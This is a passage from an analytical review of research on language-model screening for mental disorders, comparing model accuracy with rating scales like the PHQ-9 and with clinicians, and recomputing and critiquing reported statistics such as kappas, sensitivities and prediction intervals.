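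| ADHD (ASRS, 10) | 57 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.48 |
| Bipolar disorder (MDQ, 7) | 45 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.19 |
| OCD (BOCS, 8) | 32 | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.88 / 0.52 | 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.03 |
| Eating disorders (EDE-QS, 18) | 32 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| Autism (RAADS-14, 14) | 31 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.90 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.01 |
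| Substance use (DUDIT, 25) | 31 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.29 / 0.28 |

Take the model's result for OCD. Of the 303 people, 32 reported the diagnosis and 271 did not. The model flagged 0.89 × 32 = 28.5 of the first group and cleared 0.88 × 271 = 238.5 of the second, so it agreed with the diagnoses for 267 people, or 88.1%. It flagged 61 people in all, which is 20.1% of the sample, while 10.6% had the diagnosis. By chance alone, the two would agree on (0.201 × 0.106) + (0.799 × 0.894) = 73.6% of people. Kappa is therefore

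(0.881 − 0.736) / (1 − 0.736) = 0.55

and not 0.89. The difference matters in practice, because a kappa of 0.89 suggests a test that hardly ever errs. By these figures, more than half of the people whom the model flagged for OCD had not reported the diagnosis.

The printed kappas look like percentage agreement that has been mislabelled. For every disorder except depression and anxiety, they are within about 0.02 of the percentage agreement. Another table in the article supports this. The printed kappa between the model and the substance use scale is 0.72, but the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.09. For ADHD, the kappa is 0.82 and the correlation is 0.35. Scores so weakly correlated would almost never produce kappas that high. Mislabelling doesn't explain the values for depression and anxiety, where the model's agreement with the diagnoses works out at 63% and 54% but the printed kappas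 are 0.54 and 0.45.

The reported sensitivities and specificities may also be wrong. Of 32 people with OCD, a test can flag 28, a sensitivity of 0.88, or 29, a sensitivity of 0.91, but no whole number gives the reported 0.89. The OCD scale's 0.57 is also impossible with 32 people, as is the model's 0.85 for eating disorders. Missing data for a few participants could explain these figures. It is harder to explain why the model's sensitivity and specificity are within 0.03 of each other for seven disorders, because a fixed threshold normally makes one higher than the other, by an amount that varies between disorders.

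The recomputed kappas are therefore only as reliable as the figures used to calculate them, but they show that the article's tables can't all be right. By these kappas, the model still leads on eight disorders, as the press release states, but by only about 0.01 for ADHD and substance use. Sikström and colleagues offer the data, except the interview text, on request, so an outside researcher could settle most of these questions by recounting the people flagged.

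### Scales that perform near chance

Even if the sensitivities and specificities are correct, a pair that adds up to about 1 means the test tells us almost nothing about who has the diagnosis. A test that flagged 60% of people at random would have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.40, and flagging any other percentage at random would also give a sum of 1.

The PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity sum to 0.66 + 0.43 = 1.09 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.98 to 1.20), compared with 1.70 in the studies with semi-structured interviews that Negeri and colleagues pooled. The model did somewhat better on depression, at 1.19, but its sum for anxiety was only 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02, which is indistinguishable from guessing. It flagged about 71 of the 117 people who had not reported an anxiety diagnosis. Only 62 of those 117 had any other disorder, so the model must have flagged at least nine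 healthy controls for generalised anxiety disorder.

Some of the PHQ-9's poor result comes from the comparison group. Half of the 110 people without a depression diagnosis had another mental disorder, and many disorders disturb sleep, energy and concentration, which the PHQ-9 also measures. Some probably also comes from people who were diagnosed long ago and no longer had many symptoms, since the PHQ-9 covers only the past two weeks. Neither explanation works well for autism, which is lifelong. The autism scale had a sensitivity of 0.54 and a specificity of 0.49, no better than chance, and the model's lead was largest for autism.

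A second study makes that result look even stranger. In *MAQuA*, Varadarajan, Xu and colleagues (2025) recruited 523 people through Prolific who had at least one of the same nine disorders, again with about 50 per disorder, and gave them the same scales. Three of the researchers also worked on the Alba study, and the two samples probably overlap heavily. *MAQuA* reports the correlation between each scale's score and having the matching diagnosis. For the Alba study, one can calculate the correlation between being flagged by the scale and having the diagnosis.

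| Scale for | Correlation with diagnosis, MAQuA | Correlation with diagnosis, Alba study (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Anxiety | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Depression | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| PTSD | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| OCD | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Substance use | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Eating disorders | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| ADHD | 0.07 | 0.51 |

The order of the scales is almost reversed between the two studies, although the Alba figures should only be a little lower throughout, because a yes-or-no result contains less information than a full score. The autism scale is the best of the nine in one study and the worst in the other, and the ADHD scale does the opposite. If about 10% of a sample has autism, a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.88, which is a good result. Differences between the samples could explain part of the reversal, and Varadarajan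 and colleagues note that many people with ADHD dropped out of theirs. But a reversal this complete seems more likely to come from a mistake, in either study, in scoring the scales or matching them to diagnoses. If the mistake is in the Alba study, the scale that the model beat by the most was not tested fairly.

*MAQuA* also contains a head-to-head comparison. Participants answered 48 open questions, mostly with a few descriptive words, and a regression on vectors learned to predict all the scale scores at once. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.252 with people's diagnoses, compared with 0.253 for the scales. The language model did better on substance use (0.27 against 0.10) but much worse on autism (0.22 against 0.45). Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that it may have beaten some scales because certain diagnoses were over-represented, outdated or wrong. Their main aim was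 to ask fewer questions. When a program chose each new question for the information it was likely to add, depression scores stabilized after 12 questions instead of 42.

Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have told Alba their diagnosis during the interview, which would give the model an advantage unrelated to recognising symptoms. The reference standard was the diagnosis that the same people had reported, so anyone who wrote "I was diagnosed with OCD years ago" gave the model the answer. The rating scales had no place to enter a diagnosis. Sikström and colleagues think this happened in only a few cases, but a few would be enough to affect the results for the rarer disorders. The gap in sensitivity between the model and the OCD scale is 0.32, or about ten people out of 32. The researchers could test for this effect by deleting the names of disorders from the transcripts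 and having the model score them again.

Sikström and colleagues list reliance on self-reported diagnoses as their first limitation. People may misremember or misunderstand what a clinician told them, and the original assessments will have varied in quality. They say a better design would have a clinician interview participants at the time of the AI assessment. They also note that people recruited online may be unusually comfortable with technology, and that the model could not use facial expressions or tone of voice.

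### Telling depression from anxiety

Sikström and colleagues also claim that the model separates disorders better than the scales do. People who score high on the PHQ-9 usually also score high on the GAD-7, even if they have only one of the diagnoses. The researchers measured this overlap by correlating the results for each pair of disorders, and compared these correlations with those between the diagnoses.

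| Pair of disorders | Scales | Diagnoses | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and anxiety | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Depression and PTSD | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Depression and eating disorders | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Depression and bipolar disorder | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average of all 36 pairs | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

On average, the model's correlations between pairs of conditions are closer to those between the diagnoses than the scales' correlations are, and they are lower than the scales' for 31 of the 36 pairs. For depression and anxiety, the pair that the researchers emphasise, the diagnoses occur together much more often than the model's results suggest. The model's correlations are higher than the scales' for depression and eating disorders, and for depression and bipolar disorder.

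Part of the gap between 0.79 and 0.44 arises because scale scores take many values, whereas a diagnosis is either present or absent. If two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.79 and someone splits each at its median into "high" and "low", the categories correlate at only (2/π) × arcsin(0.79) = 0.58. More than half of the gap would disappear if the researchers calculated both correlations from the same form of data.

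A model can also produce a low correlation between disorders without distinguishing them. Random error in two measures pulls their correlation towards zero, so a model that picked its likelihoods at random would show no correlation between disorders. This is a plausible explanation for Alba's results, because its anxiety results had almost no relation to people's anxiety diagnoses. The interview's design may have lowered the correlation further. After the model reached a preliminary diagnosis, the validation phase covered the criteria for that disorder, so the model collected less information about the others. Sikström and colleagues themselves suggest that second diagnoses may have received less attention when another disorder dominated the conversation.

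The same article has some better evidence that the model can separate depression from anxiety. The model's results correlated with the matching scale at 0.48 for depression and 0.38 for anxiety, while the two mismatched correlations were 0.36 and 0.24. The model was therefore detecting something specific to each disorder, at least as the scales measure it. A direct test would measure how well each method distinguishes between people who have only one of the two diagnoses.

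Tabesh, Mirström and colleagues (2025), in *Question-based computational language approach outperform ratings scale*, tested that more directly. They compared how well participants' words and the two scales distinguished people who reported a diagnosis of depression, people who reported one of anxiety, and healthy controls. Participants answered open questions with either descriptive keywords or autobiographical narratives. The researchers used the scales both as ordinary totals and as separate items whose weights a machine-learning model could learn.

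They report effect sizes as φ, which normally stands for a correlation. Correlations can't exceed 1, but some of these values do, so they are presumably differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations. If so, and if the scores are normally distributed, the values can be converted to approximate AUCs.

| Comparison | Method | Effect size | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety against healthy | Narratives | 1.58 | 0.87 |
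| Depression against healthy | Narratives | 1.38 | 0.84 |
| Depression against anxiety | Keywords | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Depression against anxiety | PHQ-9, separate items | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Depression against anxiety | GAD-7, separate items | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Depression against anxiety | Words and scales combined | 1.39 | 0.84 |

Narratives worked best for telling either patient group from healthy people. For telling depression from anxiety, keywords worked better than the scale totals, but not once the researchers analysed the scales item by item. This makes sense because people with the same total can have quite different symptoms, and those differences could help tell the two disorders apart.

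The comparison with totals is still relevant to clinics, which use totals, but it tests the source of the information and the method of analysis together. It favours the words because a learned model analyses them, while the questionnaire answers are simply added up. When both were analysed with a learned model, the answers to the nine or seven questionnaire items did slightly better. Tabesh and colleagues' title states that language outperforms the scales, but they conclude more accurately in their abstract that it does so "often, but not in all cases".

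### Combining open answers with scales

Tabesh and colleagues obtained their largest effect for depression against anxiety, 1.39, by using words and scales together. This was well above the effect of either method alone, and combining them helped whether the researchers used scale totals or separate items, so the words and scales must have contained partly different information about which diagnosis a person had reported. That information could still include something other than symptoms, such as a mention of treatment in a narrative.

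*The ALIRT Model* (Böhme, 2024), a master's thesis on diagnosing common mental disorders, also found that a model with both open answers and rating scales did better than the alternatives. Böhme describes the findings as limited. The thesis is unlikely to be independent support, because it shares its title with the unpublished study that supplied the Alba scales.

Combining rating scales with descriptive words does not always help. Sikström, Valavičiūtė and colleagues (2024), in *Question-based computational language approach outperforms rating scales in quantifying emotional states*, had 297 people write about a time when they had felt depression, anxiety, satisfaction or harmony, without using the word itself. Another 434 people each read one of these stories, summed up the writer's emotions in five words, and filled in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and two well-being scales as they thought the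 writer would have. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict which of the four emotions each story was about. For readers who were not health professionals, the model was right 44% of the time from the scales, 63% from the words and 64% from both, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The scales added almost nothing here, but they were poorly suited to the task. A reader can answer "worried, tense, afraid" after a story about anxiety, whereas the PHQ-9 covers the writer's appetite and sleep, which the story may never mention. The analysis also seems to have used the scales poorly. It correctly classified 88% of the depression stories but only 2% of the anxiety stories, and its overall accuracy fell from 44% to 30% when it used all 26 items instead of the four totals. The items contain all the information in the totals, so a well-fitted model should not have lost that much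 accuracy. Participants did not need to have a diagnosis, and the result is better evidence about naming emotions than about detecting disorders.

A more careful way to combine language models with rating scales is to treat a model's rating of a text as another questionnaire item. Watson, O'Connor and colleagues did this in *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items* (2025) with 693 upper-secondary students in Shaanxi, China. The students had answered a depression scale, written one essay and completed 12 unfinished sentences. The researchers kept 19 of the scale's items.

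1. DeepSeek-V3.1, a downloadable language model, rated each of the 13 texts from 1 to 5 in four different ways. One prompt asked how the student compared with a typical peer, for instance, and another how much clinical concern the text raised. This gave 52 candidate items.
2. The researchers added each candidate to the 19 scale items in turn and calculated how much more precisely the longer test measured depression. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a person's position on an underlying trait from the pattern of their answers.
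3. They kept the most informative rating of each text, and built one test with all 13 and another with the best five.
4. They tried both tests on 231 students whose data they had not used in the earlier steps.

In simulations where a program chose each item based on earlier answers, the better of the two combined tests measured 46.3% of students with high precision after ten items, compared with 35.5% for the scale alone. The text ratings provided as much information as up to 6.3 extra scale items, and the combined scores agreed more closely with students' own ratings of their suicidal intent. Because the model is downloadable, others can repeat the scoring later with the same version.

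The gain is real but probably smaller than it looks. Students answered the scale from 0 to 10, but many chose only the two ends, so the researchers reduced every answer to high or low. This discarded some of the scale's information, leaving more for the text to add. Counting items also treats writing a text as equal to ticking a box, although even completing an unfinished sentence takes longer. The researchers also selected ratings by how well they fitted the trait that the scale already measures. A rating that picked up something the 19 items miss would have looked uninformative and been dropped, so the method can make a depression scale more precise without making it better at identifying who has depression.

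## Studies that check models against clinicians and diagnostic interviews

Several research groups have tested language models against diagnoses from structured interviews or against psychiatrists' ratings. This is a harder test than matching a questionnaire score. The models identify symptoms in transcripts of psychiatric interviews fairly well, but do much less well at deciding who has a particular disorder. Very few of these studies also tested a rating scale, so they provide little evidence about whether a model beats one.

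### Fifteen minutes of talk about everyday events

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, used interviews with 553 American adults from research on stressful events such as illness and trauma. Despite the title, these were research interviews, and none of the questions were about symptoms. Everyone spent about 15 minutes answering the same five questions, about the previous day, a recent challenge, how they had coped with it, another unpleasant event and a good experience. Participants also completed the SCID, which was used to diagnose depression, anxiety disorders and PTSD.

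The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 Mini and LLaMA-3-8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, to read the transcripts and answer yes or no for each disorder, without showing them any examples. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on data from most of the participants and tested it on the rest. For the fine-tuning they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

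The table shows results for depression and PTSD. The specificities are calculated from the reported accuracy, sensitivity and number of cases.

| Model | Disorder | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted | Depression | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted | PTSD | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | Depression | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
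| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | PTSD | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Depression | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | PTSD | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for depression but would be nearly useless as a screener, because it missed 58 of the 81 people who had it. About 15% of participants had depression, so answering "no" for everyone would have been right 85% of the time, and the model did only slightly better. LLaMA-3-8B flagged almost everyone for both depression and anxiety. For anxiety, the fine-tuned RoBERTa found 55% of cases with a specificity of about 0.81.

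In their abstract, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues report "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" (sensitivity) for PTSD, but these figures come from different models. The model with 89% accuracy detected only 29% of PTSD cases. The model with 98% recall had an accuracy of 25% and correctly identified about 4% of the people without PTSD.

Fine-tuning gave the best balance, but the test was small. The reported figures fit a test group of 100 people, 14 of them with depression. RoBERTa identified 11 of the 14, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 0.49 to 0.95. Sensitivity for depression also depended heavily on how many weights the researchers added, and was 0.86, 0.29 and 0.79 across three settings. The main results use one setting for depression and another for PTSD and anxiety, so the researchers probably chose the settings after seeing the test results, which tends to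 overstate accuracy.

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues also say that language models can offer "substantial improvements over traditional self-report screening tools", but they didn't test any such tool. In the studies with semi-structured interviews that Negeri and colleagues pooled, the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85, well above anything in the table. The comparison favors the PHQ-9, because it asks about symptoms and the interviews the models assessed did not. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues' study does show that a short conversation about everyday events contains some information about psychiatric disorders, though too little for these models to screen with.

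### Symptoms, coping and missed cases

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, reused this dataset in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*. They gave five models transcripts from 555 people and asked each model for a short explanation followed by a yes or no. The last row of the table shows the accuracy of giving everyone the more common answer.

| Model | Anxiety disorder | Depression | PTSD | Any disorder |
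|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Same answer for everyone | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

No model scored higher than the last row of the table for anxiety, and the best result for depression was only one point above it. The models' answers were still better than guesses, since their correlation with the diagnoses ranged from 0.16 to 0.38. GPT-5 Mini, the newest of the five models, was no better than GPT-4.1 Mini on any of the three specific disorders.

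All five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women (0.91 against 0.82 for GPT-4.1 Mini). This may be because fewer of the men had depression. If so, a model that usually outputs "no" would be right more often for men, even if it were no better at detecting depression in them.

To find out why GPT-4.1 Mini missed some people with a diagnosis, the researchers then counted three kinds of terms in its explanations: symptoms, impaired functioning, and what they call protective context (coping, social support and preserved functioning). The table compares the average counts for people with a diagnosis whom the model flagged and those it missed. Each cell gives the flagged group's average first, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

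| Disorder | Symptom terms | Impairment terms | Protective terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 3.52 / 4.20* | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 1.28* |
| Depression | 3.35 / 3.69 | 0.57 / 0.16* | 0.78 / 1.33 |
| PTSD | 4.67 / 6.34* | 0.46 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 1.17 |
| Any disorder | 4.07 / 2.83* | 0.56 / 0.60 | 1.31 / 1.79 |

For anxiety and PTSD, the model's explanations contained more symptom terms for people it missed than for people it flagged. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues conclude that the model often recognised symptoms but gave them less weight when a person also seemed to be coping. It might, for example, clear someone who has nightmares about a fire but also a steady job and a supportive partner. That would be a serious fault in a screener, because people with PTSD can hold down a job.

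However, the symptom counts are weak evidence for this. A keyword count treats "no flashbacks, nightmares or hypervigilance" as three symptoms, and the researchers don't describe removing symptoms the model said were absent. Their example of an explanation for a cleared participant reports no clear signs of "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness". If the model tended to list absent symptoms when it answered "no", the people it missed would have high counts for that reason alone. This would also explain the otherwise odd result that, across all participants, explanations with more symptom terms were less likely to end in a "yes" for anxiety, depression or PTSD.

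The evidence on coping is stronger. Protective terms were associated with fewer positive answers for all four targets, but also with fewer actual diagnoses, so a good screener should give them some weight. For anxiety, the two associations were about equally strong (standardised regression coefficients of −0.53 for the model's answers and −0.45 for the SCID). The association with the model's answers was stronger for depression (−0.78 and −0.48) and PTSD (−0.35 and −0.18), which suggests that the model gave coping too much weight. Some gap is to be expected, though, because the model wrote both the explanation and the answer. The researchers also warn that a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer. A more direct test would be to add a sentence about a supportive partner to a transcript and ask the model again.

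### Models that read the diagnostic interview itself

In both of those studies, the model read a different interview from the one used to make the diagnosis. Other researchers give the model a transcript of the diagnostic interview itself, which makes the task far easier. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured the difference by testing both approaches on the same people.

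At a university, 110 participants each had a life-history interview and then answered ten yes-or-no questions about depression adapted from the MINI. The number of "yes" answers was the depression score. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 70B estimated that score separately from the transcripts of the interview and the questions. Their estimates from the question transcripts were nearly perfect, which is unsurprising because the models only had to count the "yes" answers. Their estimates from the life-history transcripts were less accurate but still good by the standards of psychological tests.

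The advantage disappeared when the researchers checked both sets of estimates against the PHQ-9, which participants had also filled in. Each set correlated with PHQ-9 scores at about 0.54. Li and colleagues argue that having a model read the diagnostic interview tests whether it can serve as a second rater, and that only separate text can test whether it detects depression. This distinction is useful, although their life-history interview wasn't completely separate, since it included questions about sleep, eating and mental health history.

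### Models and clinicians rating the same interviews

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models and 108 clinicians from three German hospitals rated symptoms from psychiatric interviews. One trained actor played a patient with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia, in unscripted interviews of about half an hour. The models and clinicians marked each of 100 symptoms from a standard German catalogue as present, absent or impossible to assess. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct answers.

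Most of the clinicians were early in their careers, with a median of three years in psychiatry. They watched the videos, while the models read transcripts. The table gives the share of symptoms marked correctly. Its last row is calculated from the reported number of symptoms for which the clinicians' most common answer was wrong.

| Rater | Depression | Mania | Schizophrenia | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
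| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Average clinician | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Clinicians' most common answer | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

GPT-5.1's overall score of 0.72 put it at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. None of its leads over the average clinician was statistically significant after correction for three comparisons. Its answers were also a majority vote over three runs, whereas each clinician worked alone. A vote among the clinicians raises their score to 0.77, although in practice no patient is assessed by 40 or 50 clinicians.

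The model and the clinicians made different mistakes. When the interview didn't make clear whether a symptom was present, clinicians tended to guess, while GPT-5.1 more often marked it as impossible to assess, partly because it had no video. Nine of the 100 symptoms, such as restlessness, depend on seeing the patient. Excluding them raises the model's accuracy to 0.85 for depression, 0.81 for mania and 0.66 for schizophrenia.

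Lenz and colleagues also simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between clinicians. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. When they did, the model gave the correct answer 69% of the time for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. Board-certified clinicians were correct 63%, 68% and 59% of the time, but there were only three to nine of them per interview. These results make a reasonable case for trying models as a second opinion, but they don't show that models match experienced psychiatrists, and three interviews with one actor are too few to generalise from. The researchers also chose GPT-5.1 because it did best on these same interviews, which they acknowledge will have inflated its results.

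A smaller pilot study, *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (2026), had ChatGPT-4o score transcripts of ten acted patients on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which clinicians normally complete. Its reliability for total scores was 0.97, on a measure where 1 is perfect, against 0.99 for expert raters. The gap was wider on individual items, where the experts agreed perfectly on 11 of the 21 and ChatGPT on only two. Errors on separate items can cancel out in a total, so high reliability for total scores doesn't mean that a model has identified the right symptoms.

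*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic et al., 2025) compared 16 models with six experienced clinicians on real life-story interviews in Polish. Three of the seven interviewees had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder and one was healthy. On a score that combined diagnosis and severity, two Gemini Pro models averaged 65% and the clinicians averaged 44%. This compares the best models with the average clinician. For diagnosis alone, 12 of the 16 models scored exactly 57%, the score a model would get by recognising the borderline and healthy cases and missing every narcissistic one. Overall, the models detected 98% of the borderline cases and under 4% of the narcissistic ones. The clinicians detected a third of the narcissistic cases and agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.11).

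### The right category and the wrong disorder

*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MentalDx Bench, which tests models on a wider range of psychiatric disorders than seven interviews could cover. It uses 712 hospital records spanning 76 disorders in 16 categories of the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Two senior psychiatrists labelled each record independently and agreed with a kappa above 0.8. The models received each record with a list of possible answers and had to choose one category and one disorder.

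Alibaba's Qwen3-Max chose the right category for 83% of the records, more than any other general model, but the right disorder for only 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best general model on disorders, at 60%, and chose the right category for 81%.

Some of this drop is expected, since there are 76 disorders to choose from and only 16 categories. It still matters for patients because disorders in the same category can need different treatment, as depression and bipolar disorder do. Among the 97 records of mood disorders, Qwen3-Max named the right disorder in 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 40%. For anxiety disorders, Qwen3-Max was right in 50% and Claude in 89%.

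Psychiatrists reviewed 360 wrong answers, 20 from each of the 18 models tested. The most common problems were faulty inferences (25%), failing to identify the disorder (22%) and overlooking symptoms (21%). Sun and colleagues argue that models match symptom words to disorder names instead of ruling out alternatives as a psychiatrist would. They give this as a reason for building their own model, which they trained to rule out alternatives and which outperformed the others.

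MentalDx Bench is a poor guide to how a screener would perform. Its records are clinicians' notes with the patient's history and examination findings, so a professional had already asked the questions and selected what mattered. The researchers also removed ambiguous records and patients with more than one disorder. The notes and the exclusions made the models' task easier than a screener's. On the other hand, the researchers sampled evenly across disorders, so rare conditions count for much more than they would in a clinic.

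### Pooled results and prediction intervals

Two systematic reviews from late 2026 draw on some of the same studies but give quite different impressions. The more cautious one, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), covers 66 studies of general-purpose models. Of these, 29 were on screening or diagnosis, and only two of those were prospective. Eight studies reported enough data to combine.

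| Model | Estimates | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.38–0.97 | 0.02–1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.13–0.97 | 0.00–1.00 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.33–0.82 | 0.10–0.96 |

GPT-4's specificity was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.91 and a prediction interval of 0.10 to 0.99.

A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average across all settings. A prediction interval gives a plausible range for the true value in one new setting, such as a clinic that is thinking of using the model. By a common formula, it is

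average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

where SE is the uncertainty in the average, τ is how much the true values vary between settings (as a standard deviation), and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. Researchers do the calculation on a transformed scale that keeps the result between 0 and 1. More studies reduce SE but not τ, so if a test really does work better in some places than others, the prediction interval stays wide however many studies there are. With only four studies, t is also 4.3 instead of about 2.

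With a prediction interval for sensitivity of 0.02 to 1.00, these four estimates give a clinic almost no basis for predicting how GPT-4 would perform. The lower bound doesn't mean that GPT-4 is likely to miss 98% of cases. The studies were very different. GPT-3.5 had a sensitivity of 0.20 for PTSD in one study of women's accounts of childbirth, and 0.93 for depression in another study of diaries. Leung and colleagues combined depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk because there were too few studies to analyse them separately. Half of the eight studies used a symptom scale as the reference standard, so the average is only partly a comparison with clinicians' judgements.

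Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review of 18 studies. They report that generative models had a sensitivity between 0.84 and 0.93 and a specificity between 0.80 and 0.96 for depression and anxiety, which they call "clinically relevant performance".

These ranges make the models look better than the underlying studies do. The highest sensitivity (0.93) and the highest specificity (0.96) both match results from the diary study by Shin and colleagues, but the first is for GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning and the second is for a fine-tuned version. The version without fine-tuning had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.844, so its specificity must have been about 0.76, which is below the reported range. Of the five studies in the review's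 chart of sensitivities, only the diary study concerns depression, and none concerns anxiety. The other four are about cognitive impairment, schizophrenia and PTSD.

The review reports a correlation of up to 0.96 between models and experts on suicide risk, from a test that used 24 written scenarios and no patients. All three models rated replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than the experts did. A correlation doesn't detect this kind of error, because it stays high if a model is too lenient by the same amount every time.

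The reviews differ in tone mainly because they summarise results differently. Morales Gil and colleagues list individual results without confidence intervals, which most of the original studies didn't report, and emphasise the best ones in their summary. Leung and colleagues estimate an average and its uncertainty. The reviews also cover different systems. Morales Gil and colleagues include fine-tuned models and classifiers trained for one task, which often do better than prompting. Leung and colleagues exclude them. The reviews largely agree on practice, and both teams say that the tools need professional supervision. Leung and colleagues also rate the evidence on screening and diagnosis as low in certainty. Their review is the better guide to what a clinic can expect from a general-purpose model.

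A third review, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2026), concludes that language models screen for depression about as well as the PHQ-9 at its usual cut-off. The evidence it summarises comes from very varied groups of people. Accuracy is also hard to compare across studies because it can vary with the type of interview used, as seen earlier with the PHQ-9, whose sensitivity ranges from 0.64 to 0.85.

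All the models in the pooled analysis are now old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, GPT-3.5 from 2022 and GPT-4 from 2023. LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini are also well behind current models. Even GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best in the 2026 benchmarks, date from autumn 2025 and have successors. Newer models may well interpret transcripts better, but they can't recover information about symptoms that nobody asked about and the patient never mentioned.

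### The missing comparison with rating scales

The most useful study would test a language-model screener and the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 on the same people and compare both results with a structured diagnostic interview. We know of no such study.

In the closest study, Jin and colleagues tested a ChatGPT-4o interview in Zhengzhou against a psychiatrist's diagnosis under Chinese national guidelines. Much of the design was good. The 115 participants completed the interview and the PHQ-9 in one session, within 48 hours of their routine appointment. Half took the PHQ-9 first, and the assistants who ran the sessions didn't know the diagnoses.

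At a cut-off of 9, the PHQ-9 flagged only 7 of the 28 people with depression. The researchers therefore used a cut-off of 5, which worked best in this sample. They had chosen the language-model screener's cut-off the same way. With these cut-offs, the screener found 25 of the 28 people with depression and the PHQ-9 found 20. Of the 87 people without depression, the screener wrongly flagged 10 and the PHQ-9 wrongly flagged 12.

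The screener's higher sensitivity therefore means that it detected five more people with depression than the PHQ-9 did. Even if it found everyone the PHQ-9 found and five more, which is the most favourable possibility, the usual test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.06, just short of statistical significance. The difference in AUC (0.95 against 0.86) is stronger evidence because it uses the full range of scores, but it comes from the same 28 people with depression, none of them severely ill.

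The study also can't show whether the language model was responsible for the better result. The screener's questions came from a Beck depression scale, so it differed from the PHQ-9 in content as well as format. That scale might have done just as well on paper. A separate group of 67 students took both the paper and chat versions, but the researchers asked them only how satisfied they were with each.

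Each of Li and colleagues' 110 participants had a PHQ-9 score, a structured depression interview and a life-history transcript for a model to read. The researchers used the PHQ-9 as an outside check on the models and didn't compare its accuracy with theirs. Their data could show whether the PHQ-9 or the models' life-history estimates agreed more closely with the interview, although a university sample of that size would probably include few people with major depression.

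## Experiments that change the model and keep the patient's words fixed

A completed PHQ-9 has the same total whoever adds it up. But the developer of a language-model screener has to choose a model, word the instructions, pick an answer format and turn the output into a score, and other reasonable choices may give the same patient a different result. Most of the studies described so far tested only a few of the possible set-ups, so they can't show how much their results depended on those choices. To measure that, a researcher has to run the same transcripts through many different set-ups.

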